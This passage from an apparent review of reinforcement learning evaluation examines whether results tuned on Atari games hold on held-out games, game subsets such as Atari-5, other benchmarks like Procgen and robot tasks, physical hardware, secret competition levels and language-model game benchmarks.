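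### When settings change a ranking

A sweep can show that an algorithm's settings are specific to certain games without showing that published rankings are wrong. If two algorithms' scores both drop by 0.3 when researchers stop tuning them for each game, the better one stays ahead. The four algorithms in the cross-environment benchmark also kept their order, even though one of them collapsed on two tasks.

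The ranking of algorithms is more likely to change when they were tuned unequally, as SimPLe and Rainbow were. IQL and BCQ swapped ranks when both moved from their original authors' recommended settings to a full search. Comparing two close relatives of DQN with the same borrowed settings is probably safer, if Obando-Ceron and colleagues are right that such agents mostly perform best with the same values, but they tested only one pair.

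A direct test on Atari would tune two algorithms with the same search on a few games and then compare them on the rest. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 settings as a practical budget. With five seeds, trying 50 settings per algorithm on five games would take 2,500 runs, and testing the two winners on the other 52 games would take 520 more. A run of 40 million frames took one or two days in the 2024 sweep, so a laboratory with 100 graphics processors of the same kind could finish in one to two months.

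## Held-out games: whether results depend on which Atari games are counted

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller version of this test in *Bigger, Better, Faster*. They developed an agent called BBF on the 26 games of Atari 100k, then ran it on 29 other Atari games. The agent trained from scratch on every game, so the results reflect how well its design and settings work across games, not how brittle any one trained policy is.

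### BBF on the other 29 games

BBF was developed from Rainbow through two intermediate agents, SPR and SR-SPR. SPR also trains the network to predict its own internal description of future screens. SR-SPR adds periodic resets, which push the network's weights towards random values so that it doesn't stay fitted to its earliest experience. BBF has a much larger network and stronger resets, and it makes eight updates per decision, compared with one in Data-Efficient Rainbow. After each reset, its return length shrinks from 10 to 3 and its discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997. Each of these choices gave the designers a chance to fit the agent to the 26 games.

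The table gives human-normalised scores on those games after 100,000 decisions. EfficientZero is a variant of MuZero for small training budgets.

| Agent | IQM | Median | Mean | Games above human (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-Efficient Rainbow | 0.183 | 0.189 | 0.350 | 2 |
| SPR | 0.337 | 0.396 | 0.616 | 6 |
| SR-SPR | 0.631 | 0.685 | 1.272 | 9 |
| EfficientZero | 1.020 | 1.116 | 1.945 | 14 |
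| BBF | 1.045 | 0.917 | 2.247 | 12 |

BBF scored significantly lower on the other 29 games, which the paper covers in graphs. This isn't clear evidence of overfitting, because the two groups of games aren't equally hard. Agents can make progress on the 26 games in two hours, and the rest include harder games such as Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture.

To allow for this, Schwarzer and colleagues compared BBF with DQN, which was not developed on Atari 100k and had 500 times as much play. DQN's scores also fell on the 29 games, even more than BBF's did, and the two agents scored about the same on each group. DQN is a fair comparison because its five tuning games are spread over both groups: Pong, Breakout and Seaquest are among the 26, and Space Invaders and Beam Rider are among the 29. Schwarzer and colleagues found no evidence that BBF had overfitted to Atari 100k compared with DQN.

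They also removed BBF's components one at a time. Every component improved performance on the 29 games, generally by more than on the original 26, whereas one that merely suited the 26 should do little elsewhere. The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction, because they measured it as a percentage of BBF's score. If BBF scored 1.0 on one group and 0.4 on the other (invented numbers), a component that added 0.1 to both scores would account for 10% of the first and 25% of the second.

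Schwarzer and colleagues also trained BBF and two related agents, SPR and SR-SPR, on all 55 games for up to a million decisions, ten times the usual budget, without changing the settings. BBF stayed ahead throughout, while SR-SPR's advantage over SPR faded. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with DQN, because researchers had developed all three agents on Atari 100k, and any overfitting they share would cancel out. The comparison also leaves out EfficientZero, BBF's closest rival.

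The 29 games were only partly new to BBF's designers. BBF's final discount factor of 0.997 came from MuZero and EfficientZero, and MuZero had been evaluated on all 57 games. The larger network had also already done well on Atari with bigger training budgets. The results show that the last round of development on the 26 games did little visible harm to performance on the others, but not that BBF's design is independent of those other games. The results also use the IQM, so BBF could fail completely on about seven of the 29 games without any effect on its score.

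### Rankings on different subsets

The choice of games can matter a lot when two agents are close. In the scores that Schwarzer and colleagues list, BBF beats EfficientZero on 16 of the 26 games and loses on the other 10. If someone picked five of these games at random, EfficientZero would be ahead on most of them about 27% of the time. BBF beats SR-SPR on 22 games, so SR-SPR would be ahead on most of five randomly chosen games only about 1.4% of the time.

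Even a large lead can disappear on some selections of games. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) reports an IQM of 1.85 for Rainbow and 0.77 for DQN over 60 games. But when Castro ran both algorithms with five random seeds and calculated the IQM over several subsets of games, their ranking changed dramatically from one subset to another. Castro's comparison shows that the ranking can reverse, but not that a reversal is likely with randomly drawn games. The risk is greatest when researchers choose the games after seeing some of the results.

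Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, measured the disagreement between games more systematically. They took published scores for seven agents that had learned from recordings of play on 46 Atari games. They ranked the agents on each game separately and compared that order with the order by median score over all 46. Their measure was Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of agents in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

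A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree on only half the pairs. The average over the 46 games was about 0.49. Seven agents make 21 pairs, so a typical game puts about five of them in the opposite order to the overall ranking. Rankings based on 26 games should be much steadier than rankings based on one. But ranking the agents by mean score instead of median also changed the order, even with all 46 games.

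Dehghani and colleagues use the ALE as an example of what they call "rigging the lottery". It has no fixed rules about which games to use or how to run them, so researchers can choose an experiment to fit their method, perhaps without realising it. Researchers who run the full suite give up that freedom, but many lack the resources to run it.

### How five games came to stand for 57

In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2023) looked for a small subset of games that researchers could use instead of choosing their own. They estimated that renting the hardware to train Rainbow once on all 57 games would cost between $10,670 and $35,759. Earlier researchers had saved money by testing on only the games they preferred. One paper that Aitchison and colleagues list used only Q\*bert, Pong and Freeway.

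They built the new subset from published results:

1. They collected scores for 116 algorithms and kept the 62 that had results on at least 40 games.
2. They expressed each score s as a percentage of the human reference and put it on a logarithmic scale, φ(s) = log₁₀(1 + max(0, s)), so that huge scores on a few games would not dominate.
3. For every possible set of five games, they fitted a formula that predicts an algorithm's median over the whole suite:

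φ(median) ≈ c₁φ(s₁) + c₂φ(s₂) + … + c₅φ(s₅)

4. They discarded sets with a negative weight c, since an agent that improved on such a game would get a lower estimate. From the rest, they chose the set with the smallest prediction error on algorithms left out of the fitting.

The winners were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. In the next table, R² is the share of the variation in the algorithms' log-scale medians that the formula accounts for.

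| Games used | R² | Typical error in the median |
|---|---|---|
| Name This Game | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Battle Zone, Name This Game, Phoenix | 0.976 | 13.7% |
| Atari-5 | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Atari-10 (Atari-5 and five more) | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| The seven games of the first DQN paper | 0.756 | 38.9% |

Scores on Name This Game alone predict an algorithm's median score across the benchmark better than scores on the seven games DQN's developers started with. One of those seven, Pong, is almost no help in predicting the median because most algorithms easily reach its maximum score.

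The 10.4% figure probably understates the error. Leaving algorithms out of the fitting helps guard against overfitting in each formula, but there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five games from the 56 that Aitchison and colleagues considered. The smallest of so many measured errors will partly reflect luck, just as the best-scoring of ten equally good settings looks better than it is.

When Aitchison and colleagues tried Atari-5 on a newer paper with four algorithms, the average error was 18.9%. They suspect the cause was a difference in how the games were set up for that paper. Nearly all of the error was in the same direction and of a similar size for each algorithm, so scores relative to Rainbow's were off by only 6.7%. They conclude that using five games would not have significantly changed the paper's results, though it would have made the new algorithm, C2D, look more impressive.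 C2D's median was 3% higher than that of IQN, an older algorithm (133 against 129), but its Atari-5 score was 17% higher (111 against 95). An error of this size is harmless when one agent scores twice as much as another, but many published improvements are smaller than that.

### How much information the other games add

If five games predict the median this well, the suite contains less independent information than 57 unrelated games would. Scores on Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, two maze games with very similar rules, are more closely correlated than those of any other pair. The Atari-5 games account for 71.5% of the variation in log scores across the whole suite. They predict scores very well on 17 of the other games, but poorly on games where rewards are hard to find. Algorithms that do well on Alien or Frostbite tend to do worse on Skiing.

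Overlap between games makes it easier to overfit to the suite by accident. In the earlier example, the best of ten equally good settings scored about 0.10 too high on 57 games because it happened to suit them. That calculation treated the games as independent. Suppose instead that they form 19 groups of three, and that a setting which suits one game in a group suits the other two equally well. The inflation becomes

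1.54 × 0.5 / √19 ≈ 0.18

Nobody knows the right number of groups, and the Atari-5 results can't be used to determine it. The 62 algorithms range from simple networks to MuZero, and a much stronger algorithm tends to do better on most games. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well across a school with pupils of all ages, but is of little use within one class. MuZero can beat DQN on two games even if the best learning rate for DQN differs between them. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found many such differences when they varied the settings of a single agent.

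Atari-5 is therefore a reasonable way to rank a new algorithm against very different ones. There is much less reason to trust it for choosing between versions of the same algorithm, as researchers do when tuning.

### The temptation to tune on the test games

Using only five games also reduces the compute needed for tuning. Trying ten settings on the five games for 200 million frames each takes 10 billion frames, less than one pass over all 57 games. In the earlier example, the best of ten settings scored about 0.34 too high on five tuning games. If the same five games also serve as the test, the published score includes that entire error. The prediction formula would also become less accurate, because Aitchison and colleagues fitted it to algorithms whose designers had no special reason to favour these games.

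"Atari-5: Distilling the Arcade Learning Environment down to Five Games" sets aside three other games for tuning, Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yar's Revenge. Scores on these three predict the median score across the full set of games with an error of about 17%, so a researcher could develop an algorithm on them and save the Atari-5 games for the final evaluation.

Recent papers use these subsets in different ways. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) is the most cautious. Its main experiments cover all 57 games with settings copied from an existing agent, and it uses Atari-3 (the three-game set in the table) or Atari-10 only for additional tests with DQN, C51 and Rainbow. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) tests variations in its design on 11 games, made up of Atari-5 and six games from earlier studies of DQN's tendency to overestimate values.

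Other papers use the five games in place of the full suite. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a gain on Phoenix and Q\*bert and no significant difference on the other three, and concludes that its method scales effectively to control from images. Both versions of the agent used identical settings, which makes the comparison fairer, but two games are a narrow basis for a general claim. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds improvements on all five. It also compares two ways of updating DQN's second network on Name This Game, one of its test games. The difference was small, so using a test game probably had little effect on the results, but the comparison could have been run just as well on a game reserved for tuning.

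*Endpoint Replay* (2026) adds seven games to Atari-5, each for a stated reason, such as the unpredictable ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Five of the seven, all except Centipede and Ms. Pac-Man, are the games DQN's developers used to choose its settings. Hand-picked additions can help us understand a method, but the average over all 12 games no longer has a known relation to the full suite.

The 26 games of Atari 100k also affect research beyond their original purpose. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on the same games for 5 million frames, more than 12 times the budget for which Kaiser and colleagues chose them. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) builds on BBF's recipe for larger networks, so decisions that BBF's designers made on these 26 games still influence new agents.

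### New test images and new games

Image classification offers some reassurance about long-used benchmarks. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible, and tested existing classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But the classifiers stayed in almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning on the old ones.

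BBF's results look similar. Its scores fell on games that were also harder for DQN, it still outscored related algorithms, and its components helped at least as much as before. But there are good reasons not to rely on the analogy.

An agent must learn each new Atari game from the beginning, whereas a trained image classifier can label a new photograph of a dog without further learning. Researchers who select a reinforcement learning algorithm are therefore selecting a way of learning rather than a finished program. How well it works on a new game depends on how often the game gives rewards, how long an episode lasts and how far ahead the agent must plan. For example, a discount factor that suits every game in the suite can be wrong for a new one.

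New image tasks are a closer comparison, and the order of the models is much less stable across them. Dehghani and colleagues compared 32 image models on 19 tasks, including recognising flowers, finding tumours in microscope images and counting objects. The ranking on a single task had an average correlation of only about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative.

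Atari also has far fewer test cases than image benchmarks. It has 57 games, while CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and the usual ImageNet test has 50,000. Dehghani and colleagues explain that, in theory, a test set stops being informative once designers have seen results from many more attempts than it has examples. Image benchmarks have held up better than this worst case, partly because having many possible labels makes overfitting harder. Researchers made more than 57 attempts on Atari long ago, although the theory concerns right and wrong answers and so doesn't apply directly to game scores.

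Atari games that researchers haven't been using would be a closer equivalent of the new test images. The ALE now supports 104 games, 44 more than the largest standard suite. Running BBF on those 44 with its published settings and five seeds would take 220 runs. Based on the time Schwarzer and colleagues report, each run would take five hours on a whole graphics processor, for a total of about 1,100 hours, or less than two days with 30 processors. Training DQN on the same games would take far more computing time, but without its scores for comparison, a low score for BBF could just mean that the new games are hard.

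## Transfer studies: whether methods developed on Atari work on other benchmarks

Atari games that researchers have never tried still share the same joystick, small screen and running score, so checking whether methods developed on Atari work elsewhere requires a different kind of task. Hessel and colleagues ran one such check in 2019 and found that A2C's usual Atari design choices did poorly on simulated robots. Later, larger studies have had mixed results.

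If a method's designers had already used the other benchmark during development, a good result there shows that one algorithm can suit both benchmarks, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would work on a third.

### Rainbow's settings and a robot algorithm's settings

In most simulated robot tasks, the agent receives measurements such as joint angles and chooses forces, which can take any value within a range. TD3 is a standard algorithm for such tasks. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro et al., 2025) compares its hyperparameters with Rainbow's. Both algorithms use a discount factor of 0.99 and store a million past experiences. But TD3's learning rate is 16 times higher, its Adam ε is 15,000 times smaller, and it takes 1,000 random steps before learning, compared with Rainbow's 20,000.

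Researchers developed each algorithm mainly on one benchmark, so moving from Atari to robots has usually meant changing both the algorithm and its settings. Several teams have tried to avoid these changes by designing one agent for all tasks.

### DreamerV3 on eight domains

DreamerV3 is the best-known attempt at a method that works across benchmarks. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) tested it on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari, 3D mazes, simulated robots and Minecraft. One network learns to predict what will happen next, including rewards and whether the episode will end. Two others, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future rewards, learn from short sequences that the first network generates.

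Many of its components exist to cope with rewards and measurements of very different sizes. Where DQN clips rewards, DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.91, so the agent can still tell them apart. DreamerV3 also divides its estimated returns by their typical range, but only if that range is greater than 1. Without that limit, the division would magnify noise in tasks with almost no rewards.

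DreamerV3 worked in all eight domains tested with the same learning rate, discount factor and other main settings. It beat PPO in every domain and matched or beat specialised algorithms in most of them. EfficientZero kept the record on Atari 100k, although it reset the games differently.

The configuration varied somewhat between benchmarks. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), lists a replay ratio (the number of stored steps the agent trains on for each new step it takes) of 32 on Atari with 200 million frames, 128 on Atari 100k, 512 on robot tasks and 1,024 on a set of small diagnostic tasks. That version also used a network of 12 million parameters for robot tasks and 200 million elsewhere.

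These differences matter because update frequency was one of the main ways Data-Efficient Rainbow differed from Rainbow. However, Hafner and colleagues chose the ratio to fit each benchmark's training budget, and they found that higher ratios predictably improved performance but required more computation. A user can therefore choose a ratio based on how much computation is available, which is easier than searching for a value that works.

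### Which of DreamerV3's benchmarks were new to it?

Hafner and colleagues had probably already worked with most of the eight domains. The first Dreamer agent worked on continuous control and the second on Atari. They also report that they could not find settings that were stable across domains for several other ways of scaling returns, so they must have compared alternatives on more than one domain during development.

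Minecraft provides better evidence of transfer. Obtaining a diamond requires collecting a series of 12 items in a large, randomly generated world, and the agent gets one point the first time it collects each item. Extensive tuning would have been difficult because a run took about nine days on one GPU, so the researchers used DreamerV3's default settings. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. None of the PPO, IMPALA or Rainbow agents did, even though the researchers tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft.

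However, at the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, according to the 2023 version of the paper. The researchers had also made the game easier to learn. Breaking a block normally requires holding a button for hundreds of steps, and an agent choosing at random among 25 actions has a probability of about 10^−560 of doing this for 400 steps. They shortened the time needed to break a block for every algorithm, so the comparison was fair, but they had adapted the task to learning agents before DreamerV3 played it "out of the box".

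Fujimoto and colleagues, at another laboratory, ran DreamerV3 on five walking and running tasks from Gym, a benchmark outside the original eight domains, using the settings recommended for other robot tasks. DreamerV3 scored lower than TD3, an algorithm from 2018. It also failed to learn the Dog and Humanoid tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, although it had done well on the 20 tasks from that suite in its own paper.

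Fujimoto developed both TD3 and a rival to DreamerV3, so he had an interest in the result, but his team used the published code and ten random seeds. This result and the Minecraft result suggest that DreamerV3's settings work on some unfamiliar tasks but are not a safe choice for all of them.

### Design choices that help on one benchmark and hurt on another

MR.Q, the rival agent, converts observations and actions into fixed-length vectors. It learns this conversion by predicting rewards, the next observation's vector and the end of the episode. The networks that estimate value and choose actions take these vectors as input, so they can stay almost the same whether the agent receives screen images or joint angles. Unlike DreamerV3, MR.Q does not train on sequences generated by a learned model.

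Fujimoto and colleagues trained MR.Q with a single set of hyperparameters on 118 environments: 57 Atari games, five Gym tasks, and 28 Control Suite tasks, each run once with measurements and once with images as input. MR.Q scored highest on both versions of the Control Suite and slightly below a specialised algorithm on Gym. On Atari, after 10 million frames, it scored higher than DQN, Rainbow and PPO but lower than DreamerV3, whose network has 40 times as many parameters.

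The researchers also compared versions of MR.Q on all four of these benchmarks, so none of them was unseen. That comparison is some of the most direct evidence of environment overfitting. The table shows how the average score changed when they altered one part of the agent.

| Change to MR.Q | Gym | Control Suite, measurements | Control Suite, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler error measure for predicted rewards | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.79 |
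| Train predictions one step ahead instead of five | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| One real reward in each value target instead of three | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.70 |
| No rescaling of rewards | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.18 |

The columns use different scales. A score of 1 means TD3's level on Gym, the maximum reward on the Control Suite, and the human reference on Atari. The signs can still be compared. A researcher who developed MR.Q only on Gym might have adopted the first two changes and badly damaged its performance on Atari. The Gym gain from the first change could be noise, since its error range includes zero, but the losses on Atari are much too large to be noise.

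The last row shows the opposite pattern, with dropping the rescaling seeming to help on Atari and do slight harm on Gym. But the error range on Atari runs from −0.25 to +0.56, so this could easily be chance.

Methods can also transfer poorly between benchmarks other than Atari. Fujimoto and colleagues describe "a striking lack of positive transfer between benchmarks". The leading algorithms on Gym and the Control Suite each failed to repeat their success on the other benchmark, even though both benchmarks use the same physics simulator.

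### A learning rule discovered on Atari

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) automated part of the design process by using a neural network to work out how agents should learn. Many agents played different games at once. The network took each agent's predictions, actions and rewards as input and produced the targets for that agent's next update. The researchers then adjusted the network so that agents following its targets would earn more reward.

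Disco57 is a learning rule discovered by a search that trained agents on the 57 Atari games. Agents using it set a new record on those games, but this alone would be weak evidence that the rule works elsewhere, because the search had optimised it for the same games. The search did not use Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and the rule beat MuZero and PPO there too.

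Procgen was therefore unseen in a stronger sense than most of DreamerV3's or MR.Q's benchmarks. The researchers knew Procgen and chose the rule's general form, so their knowledge could have influenced it, but nobody had fitted the rule's details to Procgen scores. New agents trained from scratch on each new game, so this tests for environment overfitting.

The range of training environments also mattered. Atari alone had enough variety to produce a rule that worked on other benchmarks. But when Oh and colleagues ran the search on 103 environments from Atari, Procgen and a set of 3D tasks, the resulting rule did better than the Atari-only one on benchmarks not used in training.

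### New levels in CoinRun and Procgen

Procgen grew out of experiments on a different problem, how well agents generalize to new levels of the same game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on a fixed number and test them on new ones. Agents overfitted substantially when they had fewer than 4,000 training levels, and even with 16,000 they still did better on the training levels than on new ones.

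*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended this to Procgen's 16 games. Agents again overfitted strongly to small sets of training levels, and in some games they needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the training levels.

PPO, the main algorithm in these experiments, learned to handle new levels when it trained on enough different ones, so these are cases of policy overfitting, as in the earlier maze experiments, rather than evidence that PPO was badly tuned. The results show that a high Atari score is weak evidence that a policy can handle new levels, because most Atari games present the same levels in the same order every time.

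The Procgen paper also tested the effect of a fixed level order. Agents trained on one unchanging sequence of levels, as on Atari, and were then tested on levels in random order. Many that had seemed to make good progress in training did very badly in the test.

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on an unlimited supply of Procgen levels, so its score shows that the algorithm can learn these games, but not how well it would generalise from a few hundred levels.

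Rainbow usually beats PPO on Atari, but PPO was more consistent than Rainbow on Procgen. OpenAI's *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) tested both on levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where Rainbow scored about 2,750 and PPO about 1,490 when learning each test level from scratch. An Atari ranking can therefore hold on one video-game benchmark and reverse on another.

### A continuous joystick

Transferring methods from robots to Atari is no easier. Farebrother and Castro (2024) tested this in *CALE*, which introduced the ALE's continuous joystick. Each action is three numbers, two for the stick's angle and distance from the centre and one for the button, and the software converts them into one of the usual 18 actions.

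In one experiment, PPO and SAC, two common algorithms for continuous control, did far worse on average than DQN, which used the ordinary list of actions. SAC's disadvantage varied between games.

PPO and SAC probably did poorly partly because nobody had yet tuned them for this version of Atari, whereas researchers have used DQN and its settings on the games for a decade. The action format may also make learning harder, because most small changes in the stick's position have no effect on the game. Until somebody tunes all three algorithms equally, the result is better evidence that first attempts on a new benchmark go badly than that continuous-control algorithms are unsuited to Atari.

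### A robot at the controls

The continuous joystick changes the actions, but the emulator still conveniently pauses the game until the agent acts. The ball in Pong stays still whether a program takes a second or an hour to choose a move.

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) removed this feature. They built a robot that moves a real Atari joystick while a camera films the game on a small display, where markers beside the picture show the rewards. The game runs at 60 frames a second whether or not the agent is ready. The full setup costs less than $1,000.

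The joystick moves about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames of play, after a change on the screen, not counting the time the neural network needs to choose an action. Sticky actions cause an average delay of only about six milliseconds.

The agent is in the same broad family as DQN, but its network also receives a summary of its recent actions. It acts before doing each learning update, so that the update doesn't delay the next move. It learned Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo with the same hyperparameters, in four or five runs per game, each lasting five and a half hours. The experiments took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

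So methods related to those developed on the emulator can work in real time. But Javed and colleagues did not run an existing Atari agent unchanged with its published settings, so they did not test how much of the progress on simulated Atari carries over. Some of that progress probably depends on the emulator waiting while the agent computes. BBF, for example, needs about five hours of computing for less than two hours of play, so on the same hardware it could not keep up with a running game.

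In a second experiment, agents trained for six hours on one robot then played with another robot and joystick built to the same design. They scored lower on all six games, especially where timing mattered. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. The policies had overfitted to the first robot, which differed only slightly from the second. Javed and colleagues let the agent continue learning on the new robot in two games, and its performance improved in both, much as fine-tuning helped agents on new flavours.

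### Competitions with secret games and levels

Researchers can tune their algorithms to any of these conditions once a benchmark makes them public. A few competitions have kept the conditions secret, as Whiteson and colleagues described.

The General Video Game AI competition began in 2014. Entrants could practise on some games, but the organisers ranked their programs on hidden ones. The games were small, 2D and written in a special description language, which made new ones fairly easy to produce. In the main planning contest, programs had 40 milliseconds per move and could use a simulator of the game to look ahead. The top program in the first contest won only about half of its games, and programs that did well on some kinds of game did poorly on others.

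Because those programs could use the simulator to look ahead, the planning results are weak evidence about learning algorithms. In 2017 the organisers added a separate contest for agents that had to learn without the simulator.

In OpenAI's 2018 Retro Contest, teams could train agents on levels from commercial Sonic games, and OpenAI then ran the agents on levels made for the contest. Each agent could keep learning for a million steps per level, so the contest measured how quickly it adapted as well as what it had learned beforehand. According to *Retro Contest: Results* (2018), the winner scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000. OpenAI's best baseline, a version of PPO pretrained on many levels, scored 4,070.

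The leading entries were modified versions of PPO and Rainbow, so established algorithms did carry over to unfamiliar levels, though they needed changes. After two months of work by 229 teams, the leading entries beat the baseline by a modest margin.

Keeping the test games and levels secret took a lot of work. OpenAI ran 4,448 evaluations on its own machines, about 19 for each team that submitted an agent. With that many attempts, teams could have tuned their agents to the hidden levels using only their scores, so OpenAI made another set of levels for the final ranking. The organisers of both competitions also had to keep creating material, because a hidden game has to be replaced once people know it. New games also make scores hard to compare from one year to the next.

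### Language models that already know the games

General-purpose models raise the issue of prior knowledge in another form. Their training data includes large parts of the internet, which contains manuals, walkthroughs and decades of discussion about Atari games. They have this prior knowledge even though nobody tunes their learning rate for a game such as Breakout or trains them on the game before they play it.

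*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on seven games with rare rewards. On Freeway, Gravitar and Solaris, it matched or beat Rainbow agents that had trained for hundreds of thousands of steps. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, it correctly described what to do, such as fetching the key or jumping over the pit, but consistently failed to do it. The model may have worked out these goals from the screen, as the paper claims, or it may have remembered them, since the games are famous.

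*AtariBench* explains the rules and controls to every model, which reduces the advantage of already knowing about a game. It also pauses the game while the model computes its next action and turns sticky actions off. Even so, specialised agents usually beat the general-purpose models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked highest among the nine general-purpose models, while random play was consistently near the bottom.

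The models had the most difficulty following movement. On multiple-choice questions about game pictures, they scored 61% to 100% for identifying and locating objects but only 47% to 74% for judging motion. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then examined 300 turns of play by three of the models and found 106 mistakes. Of these, 41 concerned motion or where something was heading, and only one came from misunderstanding the task or its rules.

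This makes it unlikely that memorised facts about Atari account for much of the scores, because the models rarely lacked knowledge of the rules. They also had trouble tracking what was on the screen. The researchers replayed 28 turns in which the models had made errors about where things were. The models made such errors on 39% of these turns when given the full history of play, and on 11% when given only the current picture. Asking for more reasoning did not reliably help.

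These weaknesses may not last. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 93% of the motion questions correctly, compared with 74% for the best of the models that played the games. However, *AtariBench* did not test how well GPT-5.6 Sol plays.

Hidden games would rule out prior knowledge more cleanly. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) used ten commercial games from the 1990s and kept three secret. The models had to play in real time from the screen and a short description of the goals and controls. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed only 0.48% of the benchmark. With scores this close to zero, comparing the secret games with the others could show very little about prior knowledge, because a model that barely gets past the start of a game it has read about can hardly do worse on one it hasn't.
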